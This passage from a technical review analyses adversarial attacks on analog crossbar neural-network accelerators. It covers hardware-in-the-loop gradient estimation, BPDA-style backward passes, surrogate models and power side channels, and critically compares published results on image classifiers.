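4. Backpropagate from the loss to the image.
5. Change the image by one PGD step, and go back to the first step with the new image.

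The second step uses the random input only to build the graph, because the chip's values then replace the numbers that input produces.

Each substitution corrects a different part of the backward calculation. The class scores determine the starting point, $\delta_n$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the vector of class probabilities minus a vector that has a 1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If the copy ranked a different class second than the chip does, the attack would push the image towards a class to which the chip gives a lower probability. The estimated weights replace $W_l$ wherever the calculation multiplies by a transposed matrix.

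The stored input to a linear layer is also the output of the preceding nonlinearity, so the attacker can use it to find that nonlinearity's slope. The linear layer itself does not need its input to pass a gradient backwards. After ReLU, a zero means that the unit was off and a positive number that it was on, so the attacker does not also have to record the values before the nonlinearity. Other operations require more information. Max-pooling, for example, passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The next layer's input shows how large that value was but not where it came from, which the attacker must know to send the gradient back to the right place. The attacker then has to record the values before pooling or recompute them from the stored inputs and estimated weights.

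The converters between the digital and analog parts also complicate the gradient calculation because they round their inputs. If a converter works in steps of 0.1, inputs of 0.22 and 0.23 both become 0.2. Since such small changes have no effect on the output, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined where the output jumps from one step to the next. An attacker who applied the chain rule using the exact gradient would multiply the whole gradient by zero at the first converter.

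Lammie and colleagues use straight-through estimators, which keep the converter's rounding in the forward pass but treat its slope as 1 in the backward pass. This slope is wrong at every point but right on average, because the rounded output rises as fast as a straight line over many steps. The approximation fails when an input is beyond the converter's range. The converter clips the input, so even fairly large changes to it have no effect on the output, but the estimator still uses a slope of 1.

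### A worked example

A network with two inputs shows what the weights and the recorded values each contribute. A layer of two ReLU units, A and B, receives the input (1, 2), and the score is two times A minus B. The attacker wants to raise the score. The target and effective weights are

$$W_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{eff}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.4 \\ 0.5 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

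With the target weights, A receives $1 \cdot 1 - 0.5 \cdot 2 = 0$, which counts as off, while B receives 2.5 and is on. On the chip, A receives $1.1 - 0.8 = 0.3$ and B receives $0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3$, so both are on. Only units that are on contribute to the gradient, each adding its row of weights multiplied by its factor in the score.

| What the attacker uses | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
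| Target weights only | $-(0.5,\ 1)$ | $(-0.5,\ -1)$ |
| Target weights and recorded values | $2\,(1,\ -0.5) - (0.5,\ 1)$ | $(1.5,\ -2)$ |
| Effective weights and recorded values | $2\,(1.1,\ -0.4) - (0.5,\ 0.9)$ | $(1.7,\ -1.7)$ |

The last row is the chip's true gradient. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. With the target weights alone, the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.1, to (0.9, 1.9). The chip's score starts at $2 \cdot 0.3 - 2.3 = -1.7$ and stays there, because the effects of the two changes cancel. With the recorded values, the attacker raises the first input and lowers the second, and the score rises to −1.36. Once the attacker knows that A is on, the target weights are good enough for this step.

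In the example every weight is off by 0.1 or less, but unit A sits exactly at its threshold, so even a tiny error decides whether a whole row of weights counts. Larger networks have many units close to their thresholds. An error in a weight usually changes a gradient entry by a modest amount and flips its sign only if the entry was small, whereas an error in a unit's state adds or removes a complete path through the network. The recorded values should therefore matter more than the weight estimates while the chip's conductances are still close to their targets, and the estimates should become more important as the conductances drift. Lammie and colleagues report results only for the two combined, so this expectation cannot be checked against their experiment.

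In the example, an attacker could also have worked out from the effective weights alone that A receives 0.3. On a real chip, this calculation would miss the nonlinear error and that run's read noise, and the resulting errors would build up from layer to layer. Recording the values at each layer prevents this build-up.

The states in the proxy graph come from a single run and reflect its read noise, whereas the estimated weights are averaged over 2,000 products. A unit near its threshold may be on in the recorded run and off in the next. An attacker can reduce this effect by averaging gradients over several runs.

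### One run after another

The IBM chip normally works like an assembly line. While one group of arrays processes an image in a later layer, the group before it already works on the next image. In a hardware-in-the-loop attack, the next image can't be made until the chip has finished the current one and the computer has calculated the gradient, so the attack is slow and most of the arrays are idle most of the time. An attacker could in principle fill the gaps by attacking many unrelated images at once, but Lammie and colleagues attacked one image at a time. To limit the duration, they used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, 100 from each class.

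Conductances drift more during a slow attack. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.06% right after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. The rate of drift depends on the conductance and varies between devices, so the ratios between the weights change and an old estimate of $\hat G$ gradually becomes less accurate. If all conductances shrank by the same fraction instead, the gradient would mostly keep its signs.

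Reprogramming all the devices would undo the drift, but the researchers did not want to do this after every adversarial example. It would also create new programming errors, and the attacker would have to estimate the weights again anyway. Their remedy is to repeat only the weight estimate. The network of Büchel and colleagues fits on two arrays and needs about 3,000 matrix-vector products for one image. A new estimate takes 2,000 products per array, or 4,000 in total, which is less than two runs of the network. A PGD attack of 30 steps takes about 90,000. By this count, the attacker could re-estimate the weights for every image with little extra computation.

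Fresh estimates matter most soon after programming, because drift grows roughly with the logarithm of time. The weights change about as much between the first and second hour as between the first and second week.

Attacks that use only the scores don't estimate the weights, so they have no estimate to update. OnePixel compares scores from runs at different times, so drift may cause some of the difference between two candidates' scores. Lammie and colleagues see no effective way for such an attacker to correct for drift without knowing exactly when the owner programmed the chip.

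### Other stand-ins for the backward pass

Roy and colleagues do not use the weight estimate, as in the second row of the example's table. In their simulation, the actual conductances equal their targets, so the deviations come only from wire resistance and the behaviour of the devices and circuits. Their backward pass leaves out how these deviations depend on the input.

The simulator behind their crossbars makes it possible to write down the missing part. Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *GENIEx*, trained a small neural network to predict how far a crossbar's output currents deviate from the ideal ones. For a crossbar with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the network receives the $N$ input voltages $V$ and all $N^2$ conductances $G$, has one hidden layer of 500 units, and returns one number for each column: the ratio of ideal to real current,

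$$f_R(V, G) = \frac{I_{\text{ideal}}}{I_{\text{real}}}$$

A simple network has trouble multiplying its inputs together, and the current is a sum of such products. To avoid this problem, the computer calculates $I_{\text{ideal}}$ exactly and the network predicts only the ratio. The training data came from detailed circuit simulations with many combinations of voltages and conductances. Many of these combinations were mostly zeros, because accelerators often produce sparse inputs by splitting a number into groups of bits and processing the groups separately.

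By the quotient rule, the real current responds to a voltage $V_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial I_{\text{real}}}{\partial V_i} = \frac{G_i}{f_R} - \frac{I_{\text{ideal}}}{f_R^2}\,\frac{\partial f_R}{\partial V_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the conductance between row $i$ and the column in question. Roy and colleagues use $G_i$ alone. If the ratio were the same for all inputs and columns, this would be wrong only by a constant factor, and the signs would be right. The approximation deteriorates as the ratio varies more with the input. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it does vary: different voltages and conductances with the same ideal current led to a range of real currents, and the effect was stronger at 0.5 volts than at 0.25.

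The emulator is a differentiable network, so an attacker could also compute the second term. They would still need straight-through estimators for the steps around the emulator that round values and split them into groups of bits.

A learned emulator can therefore capture errors that no single weight matrix can. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the emulator with a formula that included only wire and source resistances. The emulator's predictions of the deviation were about 7 times closer to the circuit simulation at the lower voltage and about 13 times closer at the higher. The formula also overestimated how much accuracy an image classifier would lose on CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) by about 12 percentage points, because the nonlinearity of the devices partly compensates for the resistances.

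However, the emulator needs the conductances as input, and an attacker with a fabricated chip does not know them. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that one could train it on measurements from real crossbars, but this would take far more data than a linear fit. For a 256 by 256 array, a network of this design would have about 33 million parameters, compared with 65,536 weights in $\hat G$. Lammie and colleagues decided against this kind of modelling because it needs a lot of data specific to one chip. The emulator also has to model the right type of crossbar. Roy and colleagues found that an attack based on the wrong type was sometimes weaker than one that ignored the analog hardware.

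All these methods run one function forwards and differentiate another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described the general technique for software before either crossbar study. The paper examined defences that make a network's gradient useless, for instance by putting a step function in front of the network. In its attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ that approximates the layer $f^i$ that cannot be differentiated usefully, so that $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$. The attacker uses $f^i$ in the forward pass and $g$ only in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator is the special case in which $g$ returns its input unchanged.

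In these terms the physical array is $f^i$, and the attackers differ in what they choose for $g$:

| Attack | Forward pass | Stand-in for the array in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | Exact digital arithmetic | Exact product with the target weights |
| Adaptive, Roy and colleagues | Simulated crossbar | Exact product with the target weights |
| Hardware-in-the-loop, Lammie and colleagues | The chip | Exact product with the estimated weights |

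The first two attacks use the same stand-in and differ only in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using $g$ in both passes, instead of only in the backward pass, made the attack fail completely against one defence and many times less effective against another. As in the worked example, the reason is that an approximate function is good enough for the backward pass, provided that the attacker evaluates it at the values the real network produced. They tested software defences that deliberately distort the input, so their results support the principle but do not measure how much it matters for analog errors.

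Because of the approximation, each step follows a slightly wrong gradient, and Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. In their experiments, which used between 100 and 10,000 steps, the extra steps only added computing time. On an analog chip, each extra step requires another run on the hardware, during which the weights drift further.

BPDA also depends on $g$ staying close to $f^i$. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) identifies this as the attack's key assumption and proposes processing the network's inputs with functions chosen to violate it. The assumption is harder to violate with an analog accelerator, because its owner wants it to compute the intended matrix products, and the more accurately it does so, the better an ordinary matrix product approximates it.

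The same division of labour works for networks that don't use ReLUs. In a spiking neural network, a unit adds up its inputs over time and emits a pulse when the sum crosses a threshold, so its output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, run such a network on a simulated crossbar with noise and drift, and replace the jump with a smooth slope in the backward pass. They use the gradients for a different purpose, to reconstruct images typical of the network's training data. They know the properties of their simulated crossbar, so they don't need to estimate weights from measurements.

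Future chips may offer fewer values to record. Converters can take more area and energy than the analog computation, and *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes an ideal accelerator that would keep all intermediate values analog and digitise only the final output. This would require circuits that tolerate noise and device variation across several layers. An attacker who could not measure the intermediate analog signals would have to find a single stand-in for all the layers, without recorded values to show which units were on.

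## How much hardware access helps the attacker

Researchers measure how much hardware access helps an attacker by making one set of adversarial inputs with the hardware and another without it, then testing both on the same target. Roy and colleagues did this with simulated crossbars in 2020, and Lammie and colleagues later did it with the IBM chip. Both found that access helps, but the attackers without access knew different things in the two studies. In the simulation, this attacker had the network's weights but knew nothing about analog errors. In the chip experiment, this attacker had a detailed statistical model of the chip, so the measured gain was in addition to what that model already provided.

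### Results on simulated crossbars

Roy and colleagues attacked three residual networks, which are image classifiers with shortcuts that carry values past some of the layers. A ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 classified CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 classified ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The crossbar with the largest errors had 64 rows and 64 columns, and its devices had a resistance of 100 kilohms in their most conductive state. Compared with exact digital hardware, it lowered accuracy from 92.44% to 88.34% on CIFAR-10, from 71.42% to 55.48% on CIFAR-100, and from 69.56% to 62.50% on ImageNet.

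The table gives the adversarial accuracy on this crossbar after 30 steps of white-box PGD. The last column is the share of the crossbar's apparent protection that disappeared once the attacker had a matching crossbar model.

| Test | Exact digital network | Crossbar, attacker ignores it | Crossbar, attacker has a matching model | Protection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% | 74% |
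| CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, budget 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% | 83% |
| ImageNet, budget 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% | 96% |

In the first row, the crossbar's errors preserved 35 points of accuracy against an attacker who did not know about them. An attacker with a matching model removed 26 of those points. Both attackers used the same weights in the backward pass, so the whole difference comes from the layer values and class scores of the forward pass. This makes the comparison the cleanest available measurement of how much such values help an attacker.

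If no attack turns a wrong answer into a right one, the adversarial success rate is one minus the ratio of adversarial accuracy to clean accuracy. This rate is 38% for an attacker who ignores the crossbar, 67% for an attacker with a matching model, and 79% for an attack on the exact digital network.

Even with a matching model, the attack was less successful than on digital hardware. Roy and colleagues conclude that the analog errors help the defender even against an attacker with full knowledge. But their attacker's backward pass treated the multiplications as exact, so the remaining 9-point gap may reflect an imperfect gradient rather than a network that is harder to fool. More attack steps, or a backward pass through the crossbar emulator, would have helped distinguish between these two explanations.

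The simulation also made the attack easier by leaving out read noise, so a matching model gave the target's exact layer values on every run.

In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, the Purdue group (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) studied networks trained on adversarial images, the standard way to harden a classifier. They found that crossbar errors added 5 to 10 points of accuracy to these networks under white-box PGD when the attack's budget exceeded the one used in training. None of their attacks took the hardware into account. They note that hardware access had greatly reduced the gain in the group's earlier study, so their figures are probably best read as upper limits.

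### A simulation with the opposite result

Knowing the hardware seemed to make the attack slightly weaker in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee and Panda, 2020). They compared adversarial inputs made on a software network with inputs made on a simulated crossbar version of it, and tested both on the crossbar version. For a small network on CIFAR-10, with a 64 by 64 crossbar and a PGD budget of 2/255, the software-made inputs lowered accuracy by 70.28 points from its clean level, and the crossbar-made inputs lowered it by 67.92. The gap was also 2 to 3 points with smaller crossbars, and about 7 points on CIFAR-100.

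This is hard to reconcile with the simulation's design. The simulation models wire resistance and device variation as changes to the weights that do not depend on the input. The crossbar version is therefore an ordinary network with different weights, and software can compute its gradients exactly. An attacker with those gradients should find inputs at least as damaging as those transferred from another network, and could always use the transferred inputs instead.

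The most likely explanation is that PGD searched poorly on the crossbar version. When the researchers raised the budget from 2/255 to 4/255, the loss from crossbar-made inputs fell from 67.92 to 67.14 points. The larger budget permits every change the smaller one does, so a thorough search could not have done worse. Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the crossbar's robustness to gradient obfuscation, meaning that the errors make the gradient less useful to the attacker. If they are right, the result reflects the limits of this attack and does not show how much damage a better one could do.

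The pattern also varied with the attack method and the network. With the single-step fast gradient sign method, the two kinds of input differed by about 2 points or less, and the order sometimes reversed. In a network whose layers used different, reduced precisions, crossbar-made inputs did more damage at every budget.

The comparison between crossbars and software has a separate weakness. Adversarial loss cannot exceed clean accuracy, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. A crossbar that misclassifies many clean images will therefore tend to have a low loss and look robust, even if the attack fools it on nearly every image it had classified correctly. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of input, because both were tested on the same crossbar.

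### Why querying the hardware helped so much

Roy and colleagues also tested an attacker without the weights. This attacker submits images to the target, records the class scores and trains three surrogates on them, with 10, 20 and 32 layers. PGD then computes adversarial inputs against all three at once. In the non-adaptive version the scores come from an exact digital copy of the network, and in the adaptive version they come from the network on the 64 by 64 crossbar with 100-kilohm devices. The budget was 4/255, and the table shows adversarial accuracy:

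| Target | CIFAR-10, scores from digital copy | CIFAR-10, scores from crossbar | CIFAR-100, scores from digital copy | CIFAR-100, scores from crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digital network | 18.91% | Not reported | 9.88% | Not reported |
| 64 × 64, 300 kΩ (7% deviation) | 17.15% | 1.95% | 8.03% | 8.54% |
| 32 × 32, 100 kΩ (14% deviation) | 26.60% | 1.45% | 11.95% | 2.74% |
| 64 × 64, 100 kΩ (26% deviation) | 30.35% | 1.27% | 12.59% | 2.17% |

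On the crossbar that supplied the scores, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.35% to 1.27%. Removing the mismatch between the surrogates and the hardware would be expected to lower accuracy only to about 19%, the level seen when the attacker both queries and attacks the digital network.

Part of the reason may be that a surrogate learns the crossbar's errors along with the network. Its gradient then includes, at least roughly, how those errors change with the input, which the white-box attacker's backward pass leaves out. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, since the crossbar's scores helped a great deal on the two targets with large errors but not on the nearly ideal one, where accuracy was 8.54% instead of 8.03%.

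The CIFAR-10 results suggest a different explanation, because the crossbar's scores also made the attack much stronger on the nearly ideal target, where accuracy fell from 17.15% to 1.95%. That target computes almost what the digital network computes, so knowledge of another crossbar's errors should have helped little. The crossbar's scores may instead have been better training data. Slightly distorted scores can keep a surrogate from overfitting, and adversarial inputs from such a surrogate may transfer better to any target. Roy and colleagues do not examine this possibility. Testing the same surrogates on the exact digital network would largely settle the question, because a large drop in accuracy there could not come from knowledge of the crossbar.

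The surrogate attack had four times the budget, so the lower accuracy it produced (1.27%, compared with 28.84%) does not show that queries help the attacker more than layer values do. With a budget of 2/255, half that of the surrogate attack, the white-box attacker with the matching model reduced accuracy to 1.87%.

A surrogate has a further advantage on hardware that rounds its numbers. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked 8-bit networks of the kind that run on small digital microcontrollers. They assumed the attacker sees only the target's labels, and used 50,000 of these labels to train a surrogate in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. PGD inputs made on the surrogate, with a budget of 8/255, cut the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.30% to 38.00%. The accuracy of a full-precision version of the target fell by nearly as much, from 84.80% to 40.20%.

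For comparison, Huckelberry and colleagues cite another group's tests of the ZOO attack, which reduced a full-precision network's accuracy from 88.30% to 24.70% but left its 8-bit version at 87.50%. The usual explanation is that rounding erases the small input changes from which ZOO estimates the gradient. A surrogate avoids this problem because the attacker computes the gradient on a smooth network and gives the hardware only the finished image. Huckelberry and colleagues describe their attack's effectiveness as specific to quantised hardware. Judging by their own figures, however, rounding seems to hardly affect their attack, while it severely weakens some of the competing ones. A crossbar's converters also round, so surrogates may have a similar advantage there, but the study did not include analog hardware.

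The Square attack queries the target directly and needs no surrogate. In Roy and colleagues' non-adaptive tests on CIFAR-10, it had 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and accuracy on the 32 by 32 crossbar was 73.79%. In their hardware-in-the-loop tests, it had 30 queries, because simulating the crossbars was slow, and a budget of 8/255, and accuracy was 66.60%. Because the number of queries and the budget changed along with the hardware access, the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much that access helped the attacker.

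A fairer comparison keeps the number of queries and the perturbation budget fixed. With 30 queries and a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 67.50% when the attacker queried and attacked the digital network, and to 66.60% when the attacker queried and attacked the 32 by 32 crossbar. On 1,000 images, a difference this small could easily be chance, so the crossbar gave no measurable protection against an attacker who could query it. However, 30 queries is very few for a Square attack, and a longer attack might give a different result.

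The high accuracy in the non-adaptive test is probably due in part to Square stopping as soon as the digital network misclassifies the image. This may leave the image just past the boundary between two classes, where a small shift of that boundary on the crossbar is enough to restore the correct answer. An attacker who continued after the first misclassification might reduce this accuracy somewhat without any access to the hardware.

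### The wrong hardware model

Roy and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatched crossbar model by making white-box attacks on the 64 by 64 crossbar with 100-kilohm devices and applying them to the other two. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 1/255, the adversarial accuracies were:

| Target | Clean accuracy | Attacker assumes exact arithmetic | Attacker assumes the 26% crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64, 300 kΩ (7% deviation) | 90.35% | 17.56% | 43.45% |
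| 32 × 32, 100 kΩ (14% deviation) | 90.42% | 46.12% | 31.78% |
| 64 × 64, 100 kΩ (26% deviation) | 88.34% | 54.98% | 28.84% (matching model) |

Using the wrong crossbar model left the attacker worse off than using none on the nearly ideal crossbar, but it helped considerably on the 32 by 32 crossbar, where the attack worked almost as well as on the crossbar it was made for. Roy and colleagues discuss only the nearly ideal crossbar, contrasting 43.45% with 0.60% for the non-adaptive attack. However, 0.60% is their ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 17.56%. With the correct figure, the wrong model still hurts the attacker, but much less.

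The deviations suggest that a wrong crossbar model helps the attacker when it is closer to the target crossbar than exact arithmetic is. The nearly ideal crossbar deviates from exact arithmetic by 7%, which is 19 percentage points away from the deviation of the attacker's model, so exact arithmetic was the better approximation. The 32 by 32 crossbar deviates by 14%, only 12 points away from the attacker's model, so the wrong model was slightly closer. The CIFAR-100 results follow the same pattern. The wrong model raised adversarial accuracy from 6.53% to 28.21% on the nearly ideal crossbar, weakening the attack, and lowered it from 24.22% to 10.86% on the 32 by 32 crossbar.

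Attacks using surrogates trained on queries ranked similarly. Surrogates trained on the crossbar with 14% deviation produced stronger attacks against the 26% crossbar than surrogates trained on the 7% crossbar. Roy and colleagues infer that an attack works better the closer the deviation of the surrogate's training crossbar is to that of the target.

This is a rule of thumb based on three crossbars that share one device technology. The average deviation is also an incomplete measure, since two crossbars with the same average may distort different inputs in different ways. In the white-box tests, the attacker's model always had larger errors than the mismatched target, so the tests give no evidence about an attacker who underestimates the errors.

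An inaccurate crossbar model mainly hurts an attacker who cannot test inputs on the target. An attacker who can submit a few images and see the outputs can make one set with the crossbar model and another with exact arithmetic, then keep whichever works better.

### Attacks on the IBM chip

Lammie and colleagues cite several earlier simulations of attacks on analog hardware and note that nobody had verified them on a real chip. For their own test, they used CIFAR-10 and a nine-layer residual network (ResNet9). They retrained the network with random noise on its weights so that it would tolerate the chip's errors, and attacked it with PGD and OnePixel.

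The chip model in the comparison simulates the same kinds of programming error, read noise and output noise as the chip has, in amounts fitted to measurements. It reached 84.85% clean accuracy, close to the chip's 84.31%, but did not reproduce the individual programming errors of that particular chip. The simulated digital accelerator, which ran the same retrained network with rounded weights, reached 86.56%.

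The researchers compared four pairings of the place where they made the inputs and the place where they tested them:

| Inputs made on | Inputs tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Digital accelerator | Digital accelerator | Highest |
| Chip | Chip | Lower than on the digital accelerator |
| Chip model | Chip model | Marginally lower than chip on chip |
| Chip model | Chip | Lower than chip on chip |

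Attacks made on the chip fooled it more often than attacks made on the chip model, so having the actual unit helped even an attacker with a good model of its type. Attacks made on the chip still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator. The 2024 preprint plots the success rates as curves without printing their values, so it shows their order but not the exact size of the gaps. Along each curve, the attack's strength and number of steps increase together. The researchers chose the upper limits of both by looking at attacked images and stopping before the changes altered what a person would see in them.

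The small differences in clean accuracy are unlikely to explain the order. In a check on the software network during training, clean accuracy rose from 64% to 88%, while the success rate of a short PGD attack stayed between 85% and 87%. Chance is a bigger concern for the smallest gaps. The chip classifies about 843 of the 1,000 test images correctly, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The comparisons are more precise than this because every pairing uses the same images, but a "marginal" difference is still weak evidence. The researchers repeated each evaluation on noisy hardware ten times, which averages out the chip's noise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the limited number of images.

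None of Lammie and colleagues' four pairings reproduces the non-adaptive attack that Roy and colleagues used as their starting point. That would have required computing inputs from the weight file with exact arithmetic and testing them on the chip. Without that pairing, the experiment does not show how much better an attacker with the chip does than one with only the weights, or how much of that improvement a good chip model would provide.

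Like PGD, OnePixel worked better when the attacker ran it on the chip than on the chip model, even though it never uses the layer values. Part of the benefit of access must therefore come from trying candidates on the real target. The experiment doesn't show how much of PGD's gain came from the estimated weights, the recorded layer values or the chip's scores.

Attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on the digital accelerator, possibly because the chip really is harder to fool or because the attacker had a poorer gradient. In the procedure that Lammie and colleagues describe, each PGD step uses one run of the current image instead of averaging several to reduce the noise. Sorrentino and colleagues do average over simulated hardware noise when they reconstruct inputs representative of a class, but they did not test adversarial inputs. OnePixel has a related problem, because it may keep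 a candidate that scores well in one run by chance and fails in the next. If averaging closed most of the gap, the chip's advantage would depend mostly on how many runs the attacker was willing to make.

The experiment used one chip. A simulated chip with average errors may approximate it better or worse than another physical chip would. Testing directly whether attacks transfer between chips would require making attack inputs on one chip and trying them on several others running the same network.

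## Training a surrogate on outputs and a leaked signal

The attack on the IBM chip needed the inputs of every layer. An attacker with only a power meter, or a tap on one network connection, has just the network's outputs and one further signal that depends on its weights or layer values. That is too little to fill in a proxy graph, but the attacker can train a surrogate to reproduce both. Roy and colleagues found that adversarial inputs made with surrogates trained on outputs alone can already fool simulated crossbars. The extra signal is therefore worth measuring only if it makes adversarial inputs transfer better or reduces the number of queries needed.

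### Why a crossbar's current reveals the size of its weights

The simplest extra signal on a crossbar is the total current through the array. The two conductances that store the weight $w_{ij}$ between input $j$ and output $i$ both add to it, because the circuit subtracts their currents only after they have passed through the devices:

$$i_{\text{total}} = \sum_j v_j \sum_i \big(G^+_{ij} + G^-_{ij}\big)$$

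An attacker who applies a voltage to input $j$ and grounds the others measures that voltage times the sum of all conductances attached to the input. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks with Power Consumption*, assumes that the designer keeps one conductance of each pair near zero, since this uses the least power. The pair for a weight of 0.8 is then 0.8 and 0, and the pair for −0.6 is 0 and 0.6. Each pair adds up to the absolute value of its weight, so

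$$\frac{i_{\text{total}}}{v_j} \propto \sum_i |w_{ij}|$$

An attacker can also find these weight sums using ordinary inputs. Each measurement gives one linear equation in the sums, so measuring as many linearly independent inputs as there are sums is enough to solve for all of them.

In an example network with two inputs and two classes, input 1 has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 to the class scores, and input 2 has weights of 0.1 and 0.2. The attacker measures 1.4 for input 1 and 0.3 for input 2, in suitable units, and so chooses to perturb input 1. Raising input 1 by 0.1 changes the scores by +0.08 and −0.06, which changes the gap between them by 0.14. Raising input 2 by the same amount changes the gap by only 0.01.

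An attacker cannot tell from the current, however, whether to raise or lower input 1. Weights of −0.8 and 0.6 also give 1.4, but raising input 1 would then move the gap in the opposite direction. Weights of 0.7 and 0.7 give 1.4 as well, and input 1 then has no effect on the gap. In general, the loss of a one-layer network changes with input $j$ at the rate $\sum_i \delta_i w_{ij}$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $i$ before the nonlinearity. A large sum of absolute weights makes a large gradient possible, but terms with opposite signs may cancel.

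Merkel compared the weight sums with the size of the gradient at each pixel, using simulated one-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. When the gradient sizes were averaged over all test images, their correlation with the sums was 0.92 to 0.98 on MNIST and 0.87 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10, depending on the output function and the loss. For single images, the average correlation was only 0.52 to 0.70 on MNIST and 0.26 to 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The weight sums are the same for every image but $\delta_i$ is not, so the current shows which pixels matter in general, which may not be the ones that matter for a particular image.

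On both datasets, changing the one pixel with the largest weight sum lowered accuracy more than changing a random pixel. Changing several pixels at once tended to weaken the attack. Merkel attributes this to the missing signs, since an attacker who guesses has a $1/2^N$ chance of getting all $N$ directions right, about 1 in 1,000 for ten pixels.

The method also depends on how the chip stores signed weights. If the designer adds a constant offset to every conductance instead of using pairs, the current depends on the sum of the signed weights plus a constant. With an offset of 1, input 1 in the example has conductances of 1.8 and 0.4, totaling 2.2, and input 2 has 1.1 and 1.2, totaling 2.3, so the attacker would choose the wrong input. A meter on the chip's power supply would also measure the power used by the converters and the digital logic, which Merkel's derivation leaves out.

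### Adding the current to the training loss

An attacker who sees the outputs can learn the signs from them. Merkel trained one-layer surrogates on queries to a simulated target, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the mean squared error between the surrogate's outputs and the target's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$ is the same error for the current. The factor $\lambda$, which ranged from 0 to 0.01, sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$.

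Small values of $\lambda$ worked better because larger ones tended to make the surrogate overfit the current. Another reason may be that the current term adjusts only the weights' magnitudes. If the target draws more current than the surrogate predicts, this term increases the magnitude of every weight with an active input, including those with the wrong sign.

If the target's outputs are linear and the attacker sees their raw values, the attacker can recover the weights without measuring the current. Switching on input $j$ alone produces outputs proportional to all the weights attached to that input, signs included. More generally, the attacker can solve for the whole weight matrix using as many linearly independent queries as the network has inputs, which is 784 for MNIST. The current can therefore help only an attacker who makes fewer queries or sees only labels.

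The results on MNIST fit this reasoning. The current helped most at moderate numbers of queries and made no difference at large ones. For an attacker with raw outputs, it became much less useful beyond 784 queries. At best, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by about 20 percentage points more with the current than without it. The attack used the fast gradient sign method with a strength of 0.1, and the figures are averages over 10 runs.

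The gains on MNIST were smaller with labels only, though mostly still statistically significant. This is a little surprising, because a label contains much less information than ten raw outputs, so the current could add more. Merkel suggests that labels act like noisy outputs, which makes the surrogate overfit.

On CIFAR-10, using the current improved the attack by at most about 6%, and most comparisons showed no significant difference. Merkel tested many combinations of query number and $\lambda$ at a significance level of 5%, so a few of the positive results could be due to chance. Both maximum gains also come from the best of many settings, so an attacker who cannot try different values of $\lambda$ on the target should expect a smaller gain.

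In a January 2026 survey, Sorrentino and colleagues describe a follow-up by Merkel and Su that included multi-layer networks and attackers with no knowledge of the training data. Merkel and Su used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query based on earlier results, to reduce the number of queries. Their study was also a simulation, and Sorrentino and colleagues still call for tests under real crossbar errors. Additional layers complicate the measurement because an attacker can switch on one input of the network, but the deeper layers then receive whatever values the earlier layers produce. If several arrays run at the same time, a single meter measures their combined current.

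### Closer weights without better attacks

Li and Merkel (2021) had earlier tried the same idea on simulated digital hardware in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information*. Their target classified MNIST digits with about 90% accuracy and had 100 hidden units that each output 0 or 1. Digital circuits use power when a wire switches from 0 to 1. Li and Merkel assumed that the attacker could isolate the hidden layer's share of the power and infer how many units switched on between one query and the next. If four units go from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 0, the leaked signal is 2.

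The signal depends on two consecutive inputs, so they trained two copies of the surrogate with shared weights, one for each input. The loss was the classification error of both copies plus the squared error in the number of switches. The attacker knew the target's layout but not its weights.

With 60,000 queries, including power in the training reduced the average squared difference between the surrogate's weights and the target's from 0.13 to about 0.087, which Li and Merkel report as a 30% improvement. Adversarial inputs transferred about as well as they did without power, and sometimes less well. Li and Merkel suspect that the training got stuck in poor solutions, since many patterns of switching produce the same count. With 100 units, for example, 161,700 different patterns have exactly three units switched on. They also suggest that the power term acted as an unintended regulariser,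 restraining the surrogate's training in general.

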